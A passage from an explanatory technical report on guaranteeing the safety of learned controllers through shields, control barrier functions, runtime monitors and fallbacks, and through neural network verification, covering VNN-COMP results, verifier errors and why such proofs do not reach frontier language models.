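| 3 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 2 | 2 |

Round 1 removes the three states in which the robot crashes within a second even if it brakes. Round 2 removes speed 3 at 2 metres, because braking to speed 2 still takes the robot right up to the wall, moving too fast to stop. Round 3 removes nothing, so 12 of the 16 states remain.

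At 2 metres and speed 1, speeding up to 2 causes no crash in that second but makes one unavoidable in the next. A gate that checked only whether the next move hits the wall would allow this, so the shield is needed to block it.

In this game, the environment always makes the worst possible move. If the floor is sometimes wet and braking then has no effect, the environment can choose a wet floor at every step. The calculation therefore removes every state in which the robot is moving, and the shield never lets it start. Some shields use probabilities instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a chosen threshold. It reports tests with thresholds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 in a simulated world where the learner could slip into lava. The shielded learners had only a few accidents, while an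 unshielded one continued to have them throughout training. For the robot, such a shield would depend on an accurate estimate of how often the floor is wet.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to systems that learn by trial and error. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A desktop computer produced the shield from a 602-state game in less than a second. The shield never opens the valve above 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low, so neither "open" nor "closed" is a safe default for every level.

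Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model of the environment. The model can be rough, but it must include everything the environment might do. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres a second, which is more than the model allows, the guarantee no longer applies. The calculation counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. A utility should therefore add a monitor that raises an alarm when the tank fills faster than the model allows.

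### Where the cost has gone

Using a shield takes very little time because the program only turns the current readings into a position in the table and reads the entry. Most of the time and memory goes into preparing and storing the table, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. The figures below assume 100 levels per variable, one bit per state to record whether it is recoverable, and a microsecond to examine each state.

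| Variables | States | Memory | Time for one round |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.25 KB | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 KB | 1 second |
| 4 | 100 million | 12.5 MB | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 125 GB | 11.6 days |

The pump's 32-kilobyte chip can hold the two-variable table but not the three-variable one. Recording which of five actions are allowed, instead of a single bit, would take five times as much memory.

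The simplest way to shrink a safety table is to use a coarser grid. With 50 levels per variable instead of 100, a table for four variables is 16 times smaller. But each cell then covers more states, and the calculation has to mark the whole cell unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. As a result, the check blocks more safe actions, and the table can end up with no safe cells at all.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an object circles an obstacle without touching it. On a coarse square grid, the calculation marks every cell as unsafe, because each cell contains some point whose path leads into a bad cell. A grid based on angle and distance from the centre avoids this problem, because the object's distance never changes. In the paper's three case studies, such changes of coordinates often reduced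 the number of cells by several orders of magnitude. In two of the three, choosing the coordinates depended on expert knowledge of the system.

The table can also become a decision tree, a series of tests such as "is the level below 40 litres?" that ends in a set of allowed actions. One branch can replace thousands of cells because large areas of a typical table have the same entry. *SOS* (2019) reports reducing a control strategy for a car from almost 6 million entries to a tree of about 2,713 nodes. At an assumed 8 bytes per node, that tree would take up 22 kilobytes and fit on the pump chip.

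Such a reduction is not guaranteed. In the worst case, a tree's memory use grows as fast as a table's, according to *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012). Lookups stay fast, however. If each question halves the range of one variable, four variables with 100 levels each need at most 28 questions. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, according to *dtControl 2.0* (2021), which means no known method solves it quickly in every case, so software uses rules of thumb. Merging states that share an allowed action, and keeping only that action, can make the tree smaller. The result is still safe, but the learned model has fewer actions to choose from.

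Convenient tools can also lack a free-standing proof of safety. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that computes a shield and compresses it into a tree without changing any entry. To find where an action can lead, the software simulates it from a limited number of points in each cell, because an exact answer is impossible to compute for many of the systems it accepts. It may therefore miss a rare path into danger. Users can run more simulations and test the finished shield statistically, which provides evidence of safety but no strict proof.

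### A formula instead of a table

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. It gives every state *x* a number *B*(*x*), which is negative in all unsafe states and measures the remaining margin elsewhere. The margin may shrink, but only at a limited rate that falls to zero as the margin does:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -kB$$

Here *k* is a positive constant, and more general versions replace *kB* with another increasing function of *B*. At each step, a small program called a safety filter finds the actions that satisfy this condition and chooses the one closest to the model's proposal.

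Suppose a variable-speed pump fills the 1,000-litre tank and changes its flow immediately. The margin is the free space, *B* = 1000 − *L*. If nobody is drawing water and the pump delivers *u* litres a second, the margin shrinks at rate *u*, so the condition becomes

$$u \le k(1000 - L)$$

With *k* = 0.1 per second, the pump may deliver up to 20 litres a second at 800 litres, 5 at 950 and none at 1,000. If the filter runs every five seconds, the pump can fill at most half the free space before the next update, so the tank still cannot overflow. The filter needs one subtraction, one multiplication and one comparison, which any microcontroller can do.

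Most systems have several variables and actions, so the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Jäger and colleagues explain that this is manageable if the action enters the equations linearly, but otherwise it is difficult to limit how long solving could take. If the motors are too weak, there may be no solution. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter can also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the equipment. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system with limited motors is still an open problem. For these reasons, Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small devices, but they did not time a safety filter for comparison.

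### Checking only the states ahead

Engineers can train a neural network to act as the barrier function, but they then have to prove that it satisfies the conditions. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the conditions only for the states the system might reach soon.

The test case is a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying inside a permitted region. Its state has six variables, three each for position and velocity, so a table with 100 levels for each variable would take 125 gigabytes. Proving the barrier function for all states took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, the proof was unfinished after two hours.

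The runtime monitor calculates a region containing every state the satellite could reach from its current one within a set time, given the limits of its thrusters. If that region includes no unsafe states, the monitor stops there. Otherwise, it finds the edge of the area that the network marks as safe and checks the barrier conditions there. This is quick because each unit in the network is either on or off. Wherever the same units are on, the network is a linear function, so the check is a set of linear inequalities. The monitor repeats the check on neighbouring pieces of the edge and triggers a backup if any piece fails.

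The monitor also has to look far enough ahead. If it runs every ε seconds, a verdict may arrive ε seconds after the reading it is based on, and must last another ε seconds until the next one. If the backup needs *h* seconds to work, the monitor has to look ahead by

$$2\varepsilon + h$$

The satellite's monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, so a backup that needs 5 seconds requires a lookahead of 5.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor then warns in time, provided every check finishes within ε.

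In the tests, the average check took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available, even with a lookahead of 20 seconds. But the proof requires a limit on the slowest check, not the average, and the paper doesn't name the processor. More checking is needed near the edge of the safe area, where a late answer is also most dangerous.

One network, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, was known to be faulty. The monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 181 runs with a lookahead of 20 seconds. A faulty barrier function can therefore be good enough for many individual runs, and the monitor lets those continue. This makes the method useful when a global proof would take too much computation, but it still needs a correct model of the satellite's motion and a working backup controller.

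### A backup for advice

Unlike a backup controller, which can operate a valve directly, the clinic's tablet cannot treat a child itself. When the gate blocks a dose of 240 mg, the tablet can show a standard protocol, give no advice, or tell the worker to refer the child to a hospital. Ray's theory treats blocking as always safe, but it leaves out delays and repeated attempts, and Ray does not prove a separate result for escalation to a person. The clinic therefore has to establish for itself when each fallback works, much as an engineer calculates the states from which a backup controller can recover the system.

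A standard protocol is the easiest to check. For the invented drug, a printed chart could set a dose of 150 mg for every child from 10 to 15 kg, given at most four times in any 24 hours. This satisfies the weight rules for the whole group, because 150 mg is the maximum single dose at 10 kg and the minimum at 15 kg, and the daily total of 600 mg is within the limit even for the lightest child. Using the chart requires no electricity, but it requires scales, a supply of the drug and someone who can judge whether the drug is appropriate.

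Whether the chart's dose is safe also depends on how much the child has already taken. If a 12 kg child has already had 600 mg that day, another dose from the chart would exceed the daily limit, so the gate has to check the chart's dose too.

Giving no advice is reasonable if the worker can manage the case without it or if waiting does little harm. A village lender can usually pass an application to a loan officer, but a farmer who waits a month may miss the planting season. In a clinic with one newly trained worker, getting no advice from the tablet may mean that nobody competent makes the decision.

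Referral assumes that a hospital will accept the child and that transport exists. It also has a deadline that works like the valve's closing time. Suppose, for illustration, that a child with a certain danger sign has to reach a hospital within eight hours, the journey takes three, and the worker examines the child every four. If *t* is the number of hours since the sign appeared, waiting for the next examination is acceptable only if

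$$t + 4 + 3 \le 8$$

so the worker has to refer the child at any examination more than an hour after the sign appeared. The eight hours are a clinical estimate and vary between children, so this calculation gives a sensible rule but no guarantee.

As with the robot's two backups, a clinic can keep several fallbacks and use whichever works in each case. The tablet then needs data on whether the drug is in stock, who is on duty and whether the vehicle is available. If the only driver leaves at five, a child who could otherwise safely wait until six has to leave before five.

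## Proving properties of a small neural network

When the gate blocks a dose, the health worker has to find another one, and when a backup controller takes over a pump, the pump runs less efficiently. Engineers could prevent some of these interruptions by proving that the learned model never makes a certain kind of bad proposal. Such a proof takes far more computation than checking one proposal, but a single rented machine is often enough for a neural network with a few thousand parameters and a handful of inputs.

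### The question a verifier answers

Let *f* be the function a network computes, *X* a region of inputs and ψ a property of the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as deciding whether

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

which means that the property holds for every input in the region. In the clinic's example, *X* contains every child from 5 to 20 kg, and ψ is "the dose is at most 15 mg per kilogram". Since this limit depends on the child's weight, the engineer can add an output equal to the dose minus 15 times the weight. The verifier then has to prove that this output is never positive.

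To check a property, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If it finds one, the property is false and the developer has a specific case to study. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. As with the satellite's barrier function, the network is linear over any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, and standard software can quickly find its largest output in that region.

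Within a given region, some units are always on, some are always off, and the rest are undecided. *k* undecided units have up to 2^*k* combinations of states, which is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof converts logic puzzles into networks. Solving such a puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C".

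The conversion can give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each letter, with 1 meaning true. A unit that computes ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if C is true and both A and B are false, which is the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. Two more units for each letter compute ReLU(*a*) − 2 ReLU(*a* − ½), which is zero if *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these results zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which nobody knows how to do.

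### Intervals, lines and cases

Verifiers usually start with a quick calculation that may overestimate the range of possible outputs. Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and a highest value for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit adds a constant *b* to its inputs *x*ᵢ multiplied by weights *w*ᵢ, and each input lies between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ. The sum is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and those with negative weights are at their upper limits:

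$$y_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i$$

Swapping *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ gives the largest value.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = y_1 + y_2$$

The intervals for *y*₁ and *y*₂ are both [−2, 2], so the interval for *z* is [−4, 4]. But *x*₂ cancels out, so *z* = 2*x*₁ and its true range is [−2, 2]. For *z* to reach 4, *y*₁ and *y*₂ would both have to be 2, which requires *x*₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval method gives the wider range because it treats *y*₁ and *y*₂ as independent.

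Such errors grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a version of their software that replaced some of its more precise bounds with intervals. This shifted the output limits by up to about 6 in a handwritten-digit recognition network labelled 256×4, and by up to about 800 in one labelled 256×6.

A method called CROWN instead expresses the limits on each output as linear formulas in the original inputs. In the example, it keeps track of *x*₂, finds that it cancels, and gets the exact range. ReLU units complicate this because their graph has a bend. If a unit's input *x* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, CROWN encloses the bend between two straight lines:

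$$\lambda x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(x-l)$$

where λ is a slope between 0 and 1.

Suppose the example has ReLU units, so that *z* = ReLU(*y*₁) + ReLU(*y*₂), and the engineer wants to prove that *z* never exceeds 2.5. Intervals only show that *z* is at most 4. With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, the upper line for each unit is *y*/2 + 1, so

$$z \le \frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

This is better but still not enough. The verifier can now use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and calculates new limits for each:

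| Case | What *z* becomes | Highest value |
|---|---|---:|
| *y*₁ ≤ 0 | ReLU(*y*₂) | 2 |
| *y*₁ ≥ 0 and *y*₂ ≤ 0 | *y*₁ | 2 |
| *y*₁ ≥ 0 and *y*₂ ≥ 0 | *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 2*x*₁ | 2 |

The cases cover every input, so the property holds. The first case needed no further splitting, which left three combinations to check instead of four. In a large network, such savings can cut the running time from centuries to minutes.

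Interval bounds and CROWN are sound but incomplete: they never certify a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one. Adding branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks, though it can take exponential time. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and uses a graphics card to compute bounds for thousands of cases at once. Some verifiers split the input region instead of the units' states, which works best when the network has few inputs.

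### What the tools can solve

Developers compare their verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines of similar price. In 2025, teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, or one of two machines with fewer processors and a graphics card. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report results for seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

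Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances form a benchmark, and the time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours.

The main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of them, or 95 per cent. All but one of the 124 it left unsolved came from three image-recognition benchmarks. The table shows its results on selected benchmarks, including two (ViT and VGG16) from an additional track.

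| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| cersyve | safety of controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0 |
| Collins RUL | predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 0 |
| ViT | recognising images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 75 |
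| CORA | recognising images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | recognising images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | recognising images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 | 25 |
| VGG16 | recognising images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the ViT networks, but some of its instances allow changes to only a single pixel, which probably leaves few units undecided. The ViT networks contain functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The ViT benchmark also excludes instances that a simple linear-bound method could prove, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark does much the same. The shares of unsolved instances therefore exaggerate how hard a typical image would be.

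ACAS Xu is closer to what a clinic or water utility might use. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, used to advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances in at most 116 seconds per instance. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47, so a developer who tries to prove a property may find that it is false.

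In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties and found counterexamples to 647, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist such failures. The proofs cover only the small networks. Each property covers ranges of numbers that include lists matching no actual sentence, so some of the counterexamples may never occur in use.

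The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Second place went to Vibecheck, which a two-person team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple came ninth. It searches briefly for a counterexample, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the question.

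### The price of a run

The time limits put a ceiling on the rental cost. If a suitable machine costs 3 dollars an hour, which is an assumed round figure, the most that one tool can spend on each task is:

| Task | Time limit | Rental cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| One safeNLP instance | 20 seconds | 2 cents |
| One ACAS Xu instance | 116 seconds | 10 cents |
| All 186 ACAS Xu instances | 6 hours | 18 dollars |
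| All 2026 benchmarks | 147.5 hours | 443 dollars |

A small organisation could afford to verify a network like ACAS Xu even if the true hourly price were several times higher. The engineer who states the property and interprets the result would almost certainly cost more than the machine.

Software licences can add to the cost. In 2025, α,β-CROWN needed the commercial optimisation program Gurobi for some benchmarks, and NeuralSAT, which came second, used it too. CORA and NNV required the commercial program MATLAB. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, is closed-source, but its developers offer a free licence for academic research.

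A small organisation could start with nnenum, which needs no commercial licence or graphics card. It was one of the three tools that solved every ACAS Xu instance in 2025. It does less well on larger networks, and solved only 23 of the 180 instances in the CORA benchmark. SuperSimple also needs no commercial licence or graphics card, so trying it first costs little.

### Networks that fit on a microcontroller

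At four bytes per parameter, each ACAS Xu network takes up about 52 kilobytes, which is small by the competition's standards but more than the pump chip's entire memory. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller networks. One group of networks uses four measurements to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the other uses twelve to fly a four-rotor drone.

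Each network has two hidden layers (the layers between its inputs and outputs) with 2 to 32 units each. The largest has about 1,600 parameters. On a 128 MHz microcontroller, a decision takes 10 to 259 microseconds and uses at most 3.67 microjoules. The networks use between 536 bytes and 7.5 kilobytes of flash memory, which holds the program and parameters, and at most 304 bytes of working memory. Each network's running time varies by less than 25 nanoseconds because the program performs the same operations for every input.

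The last column of the table shows how many on-off combinations such a network could have if all its units used ReLU.

| Units per hidden layer | Flash memory | Time per decision | Possible on-off combinations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 536–1,248 bytes | 10–24 µs | 16 |
| 4 | 696–1,452 bytes | 20–34 µs | 256 |
| 8 | 1,016–1,952 bytes | 38–65 µs | 65,536 |
| 16 | 2,040–3,296 bytes | 81–109 µs | 4.3 billion |
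| 32 | 5,624–7,516 bytes | 207–259 µs | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A verifier could check every on-off combination individually for the three smallest sizes. In larger networks, having few inputs makes most combinations impossible. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space with a flat boundary, and 32 such boundaries cut a four-dimensional space into at most 41,449 pieces. The first layer of the largest pole-balancing network could therefore have at most that many on-off combinations, compared with 4.3 billion if the number of inputs were unlimited.

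The actual networks use tanh, a smooth curve with no on and off states. A verifier can still enclose the curve between straight lines and split the inputs into smaller ranges, but the number of splits has no fixed limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that verifying networks with smooth functions is at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks. A developer who wants a proof would probably do better to train the network with ReLU units, provided it still controls the cart well.

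Cao and colleagues settled for a statistical guarantee. They tested each network in randomly chosen simulated scenarios and required 99 per cent confidence that it would fail in at most 1 per cent of them. This takes surprisingly few tests. If a network failed in more than 1 per cent of scenarios, the chance of it passing 459 independent tests in a row would be less than

$$0.99^{459} \approx 0.0099$$

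or just under 1 per cent. But this guarantee permits a failure in one run out of a hundred, and it applies only to scenarios like those in the simulation.

The drone crashed in real flight with networks that had passed this test. These networks corrected the commands of a conventional controller, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone. Networks that flew the drone without such a controller completed the course. As with the wheeled robot that left its path, even a proof covering every input would have been only as reliable as the model it was based on.

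Even a small network can be hard to verify if the property concerns what happens over time. Proving that a controller's command always stays within certain limits involves only the network, while proving that the pole never falls also involves the cart and how it and the network affect each other. Sasaki and colleagues, who report on a sister competition for the second type of problem, call the first type open-loop verification and the second closed-loop verification.

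A controller that runs 50 times a second makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. If the calculation overestimated the range of possible positions by 1 per cent at each step, and these errors compounded, the final range would be about 145 times too wide. Engineers can avoid this build-up with a barrier function or similar certificate, because they need to prove only that a single step from any state in the safe region stays inside it.

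The cersyve benchmark contains this type of problem, with the controller, the physics and the certificate combined into one network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. NeuralSAT solved ten and PyRAT eight. The benchmark's control systems had between two and six state variables, so a similar proof is probably feasible for the cart and pole, which has four. The drone has twelve, which is well outside the tested range.

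### Choosing a model that is easier to verify

An organisation that trains its own model can choose a design that simplifies the proof, or even makes a verifier unnecessary. If the model has few possible inputs, the developer can run it on all of them. Suppose the clinic's dosing network uses 581 possible weights, the child's age in months up to 12 years, and six yes-or-no symptoms. The number of cases is

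$$581 \times 144 \times 2^6 = 5{,}354{,}496$$

A microcontroller that takes 259 microseconds per case can run all the cases in about 23 minutes. This also tests the actual chip, including its rounding, which a proof on another computer does not. As with the dose gate, the number of cases limits the method.

A decision tree is nearly as easy to check. Each branch tests a condition such as "weight below 13 kg", and each leaf gives a fixed dose. For the clinic's single-dose limits, only the lightest and heaviest child at each leaf matter. If a leaf gives 150 mg to all children from 11 to 13 kg, the dose is below the 165 mg maximum for the lightest and above the 130 mg minimum for the heaviest, so the leaf passes. A leaf that gives 130 mg from 8 to 12 kg fails, because the maximum at 8 kg is 120 mg. Checking 1,000 leaves takes 2,000 comparisons.

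This advantage shrinks if the developer averages the answers of many trees, a common way to improve accuracy. Because each tree divides the inputs differently, the number of combinations of leaves can again grow exponentially. For a decision based on a few measurements, the clinic could compare a single tree with a network on old records and use the tree if it is nearly as accurate.

Another option is a monotone network, in which raising an input never lowers the output. A clinic might want the recommended dose never to fall as a patient's body weight rises, and a lender might want a higher income never to reduce an applicant's score. A developer can guarantee this by using only positive or zero weights with an activation function such as ReLU or tanh, which never falls as its input rises. The developer can then check the property by confirming that no weight is negative.

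Interval bounds are also exact for such a network. With no negative weights, the second sum in the earlier formula disappears, and the bounds are the network's outputs for the lowest and highest inputs. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact range over a whole box of inputs. The overestimate in the worked example came from the single negative weight, the −1 in *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

But this design limits what the network can learn. If the output should fall as an input rises, the developer can reverse that input's sign, but the network still cannot learn an output that should first rise and then fall. With only ReLU units, the network also cannot learn a curve that flattens out, such as a dose that rises with body weight up to an adult maximum. The developer would have to apply the maximum in a separate final step.

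A network with negative weights may still be monotone, and a verifier can try to prove it. The verifier has to compare the outputs for two inputs, so it analyses two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of units and squares the number of possible on-off combinations. The competition's older file format could not describe such properties directly. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version can, and the 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity instances based on ACAS Xu.

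Developers can also train an ordinary network so that it is easier to verify. One method calculates interval bounds around each training example and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. Training gradually produces weights that keep the intervals narrow.

This reduces accuracy. The 2026 competition included networks trained with recent methods of this type to recognise small colour images. One network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 out of 255 in each colour value, classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a verifier could prove that the network would also classify every version altered within that limit correctly. For a network trained and verified for changes of up to 8 out of 255, these figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

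A wider version of the first network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier could prove resistance to alterations for only 60.3 per cent. The wider network may still be as resistant as the narrower one. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower one, and these unresolved cases could account for the whole difference in the proven share.

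Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 images. At the assumed 3 dollars an hour, those unsuccessful attempts would cost about 2,500 dollars. An organisation should therefore keep its network as small as the task permits and set a time limit before starting.

### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier is part of the trusted base, and it is a much larger program than the clinic's gate. SoundnessBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested verifiers on 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed the benchmark, and their tool found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of the properties, and CORA did so for 18.

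All 30 of these proofs must be wrong if the benchmark is correct, but the competition awarded points for them because its scoring did not use the known answers. Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore using those answers in future. A developer judging a tool's reliability should therefore look at its results on such tests as well as its overall rank.

Some tools also label weaker results "verified". SobolBox bases its verdicts on samples of the network's outputs, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. It gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers in 2025. For some large networks, NNV uses a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On 200 CIFAR-100 instances, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19.

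The organisers scored these results in two ways. NNV received the top score for CIFAR-100 when a counterexample had to break the property exactly, but received 19 penalties and a score of zero when the organisers allowed a numerical error of one millionth.

A millionth can matter because computers round the result of each calculation. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different totals. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth still earns points, but it cannot prove another tool wrong.

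This also affects networks on small chips. A verifier may analyse the network with one kind of arithmetic while the chip runs it with another. Developers sometimes compress a network to save memory. Cao and colleagues warn that compressing it after verification invalidates the guarantee, so developers have to verify the compressed version.

The clinic can allow for rounding differences by proving a slightly stricter limit. If the developer can show that the chip's answers differ from the verifier's by at most 0.1 mg per kilogram, proving a limit of 14.9 guarantees 15. This margin doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier. A second, independently written verifier might catch some of them, and researchers are developing tools that write out each proof so that a much simpler program can check it. If the clinic also keeps its dose gate, a false proof will lead to an unexpected block but not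 to a recommended dose above the limit.

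## Why such proofs do not reach frontier language models

The middle-sized language model in the Raspberry Pi study has 3 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. It is still small by current standards. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can be hundreds of times larger. They are too large for today's verifiers, and even a clinic with unlimited computing power would not know how to state the property it wanted to prove.

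### The gap in size

Companies rarely publish parameter counts for closed models, so a comparison has to use open-weight models, whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download. Large 4, which the French company Mistral announced in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), which cites the technical documentation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), and NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* gives 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The table compares them with two image-recognition networks from the competition.

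| Language model | Parameters | Compared with VGG16 (138 million) | Compared with the larger ViT (76,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 7,600 times | 14 million times |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 11,600 times | 21 million times |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 20,300 times | 37 million times |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the ViT networks are transformers, like nearly all current language models. A transformer uses a calculation called attention to determine how much each part of the input should influence each other part. Kaulen and colleagues report that the team behind the ViT benchmark deliberately made its networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention calculations per layer. These networks classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Even though the properties allowed each colour value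 to change by at most 1 part in 255, the winning verifier left 75 of the 200 instances unsolved.

Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, which reduces the two ratios to about 355 and 645,000. But the text determines which parameters the model uses, so a proof covering many different texts might have to include most of the parameters.

For complete verifiers, even the larger ratios understate the difficulty, because each undecided unit doubles the number of on-off combinations. If a proof about VGG16 left 20 units undecided, there would be about a million combinations. If a model 7,600 times as large left 7,600 times as many units undecided, it would have 152,000 of them, and the number of combinations would be more than 45,000 digits long. Good bounds could eliminate most of these combinations, but bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

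Attention makes them looser still. Suppose a transformer divides its attention between two words with equal scores, and the verifier knows each score only to within 1 in either direction. The difference between the scores then lies between −2 and 2, so the share of attention that goes to the first word lies between

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 0.12 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

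After this one calculation, the verifier can no longer determine which word matters more, and the next layer adds to that uncertainty.

A language model also generates its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the bounds leave just two candidates for each token, a 20-token reply has about a million possible versions, and the verifier has to check them all.

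### Splitting a proof between two graphics cards

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN normally keep a network's parameters and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting them between two cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

The first method, tensor parallelism, splits both the parameters and the coefficients. On a wide network with about a billion parameters, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 gigabytes on one card to 13.5 on each of two. In deeper networks, however, it had to replace some of CROWN's bounds with intervals, and the resulting bounds were still sound but could be too loose to prove much.

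The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half the parameters on each card and reassembles one layer at a time as needed. The bounds matched those from a single card bit for bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent in wide networks.

That saving disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin added branch and bound to get complete proofs. For each case, the verifier adjusts the slope of the line that bounds each undecided ReLU unit from below, and it must store those slopes for all the cases it processes together. In the digit-recognition network labelled 256×6, the parameters took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the parameters between two cards therefore didn't reduce peak memory on each card, which rose slightly from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. One of the ViT networks, with 0.3 megabytes of parameters, needed 1,020 megabytes.

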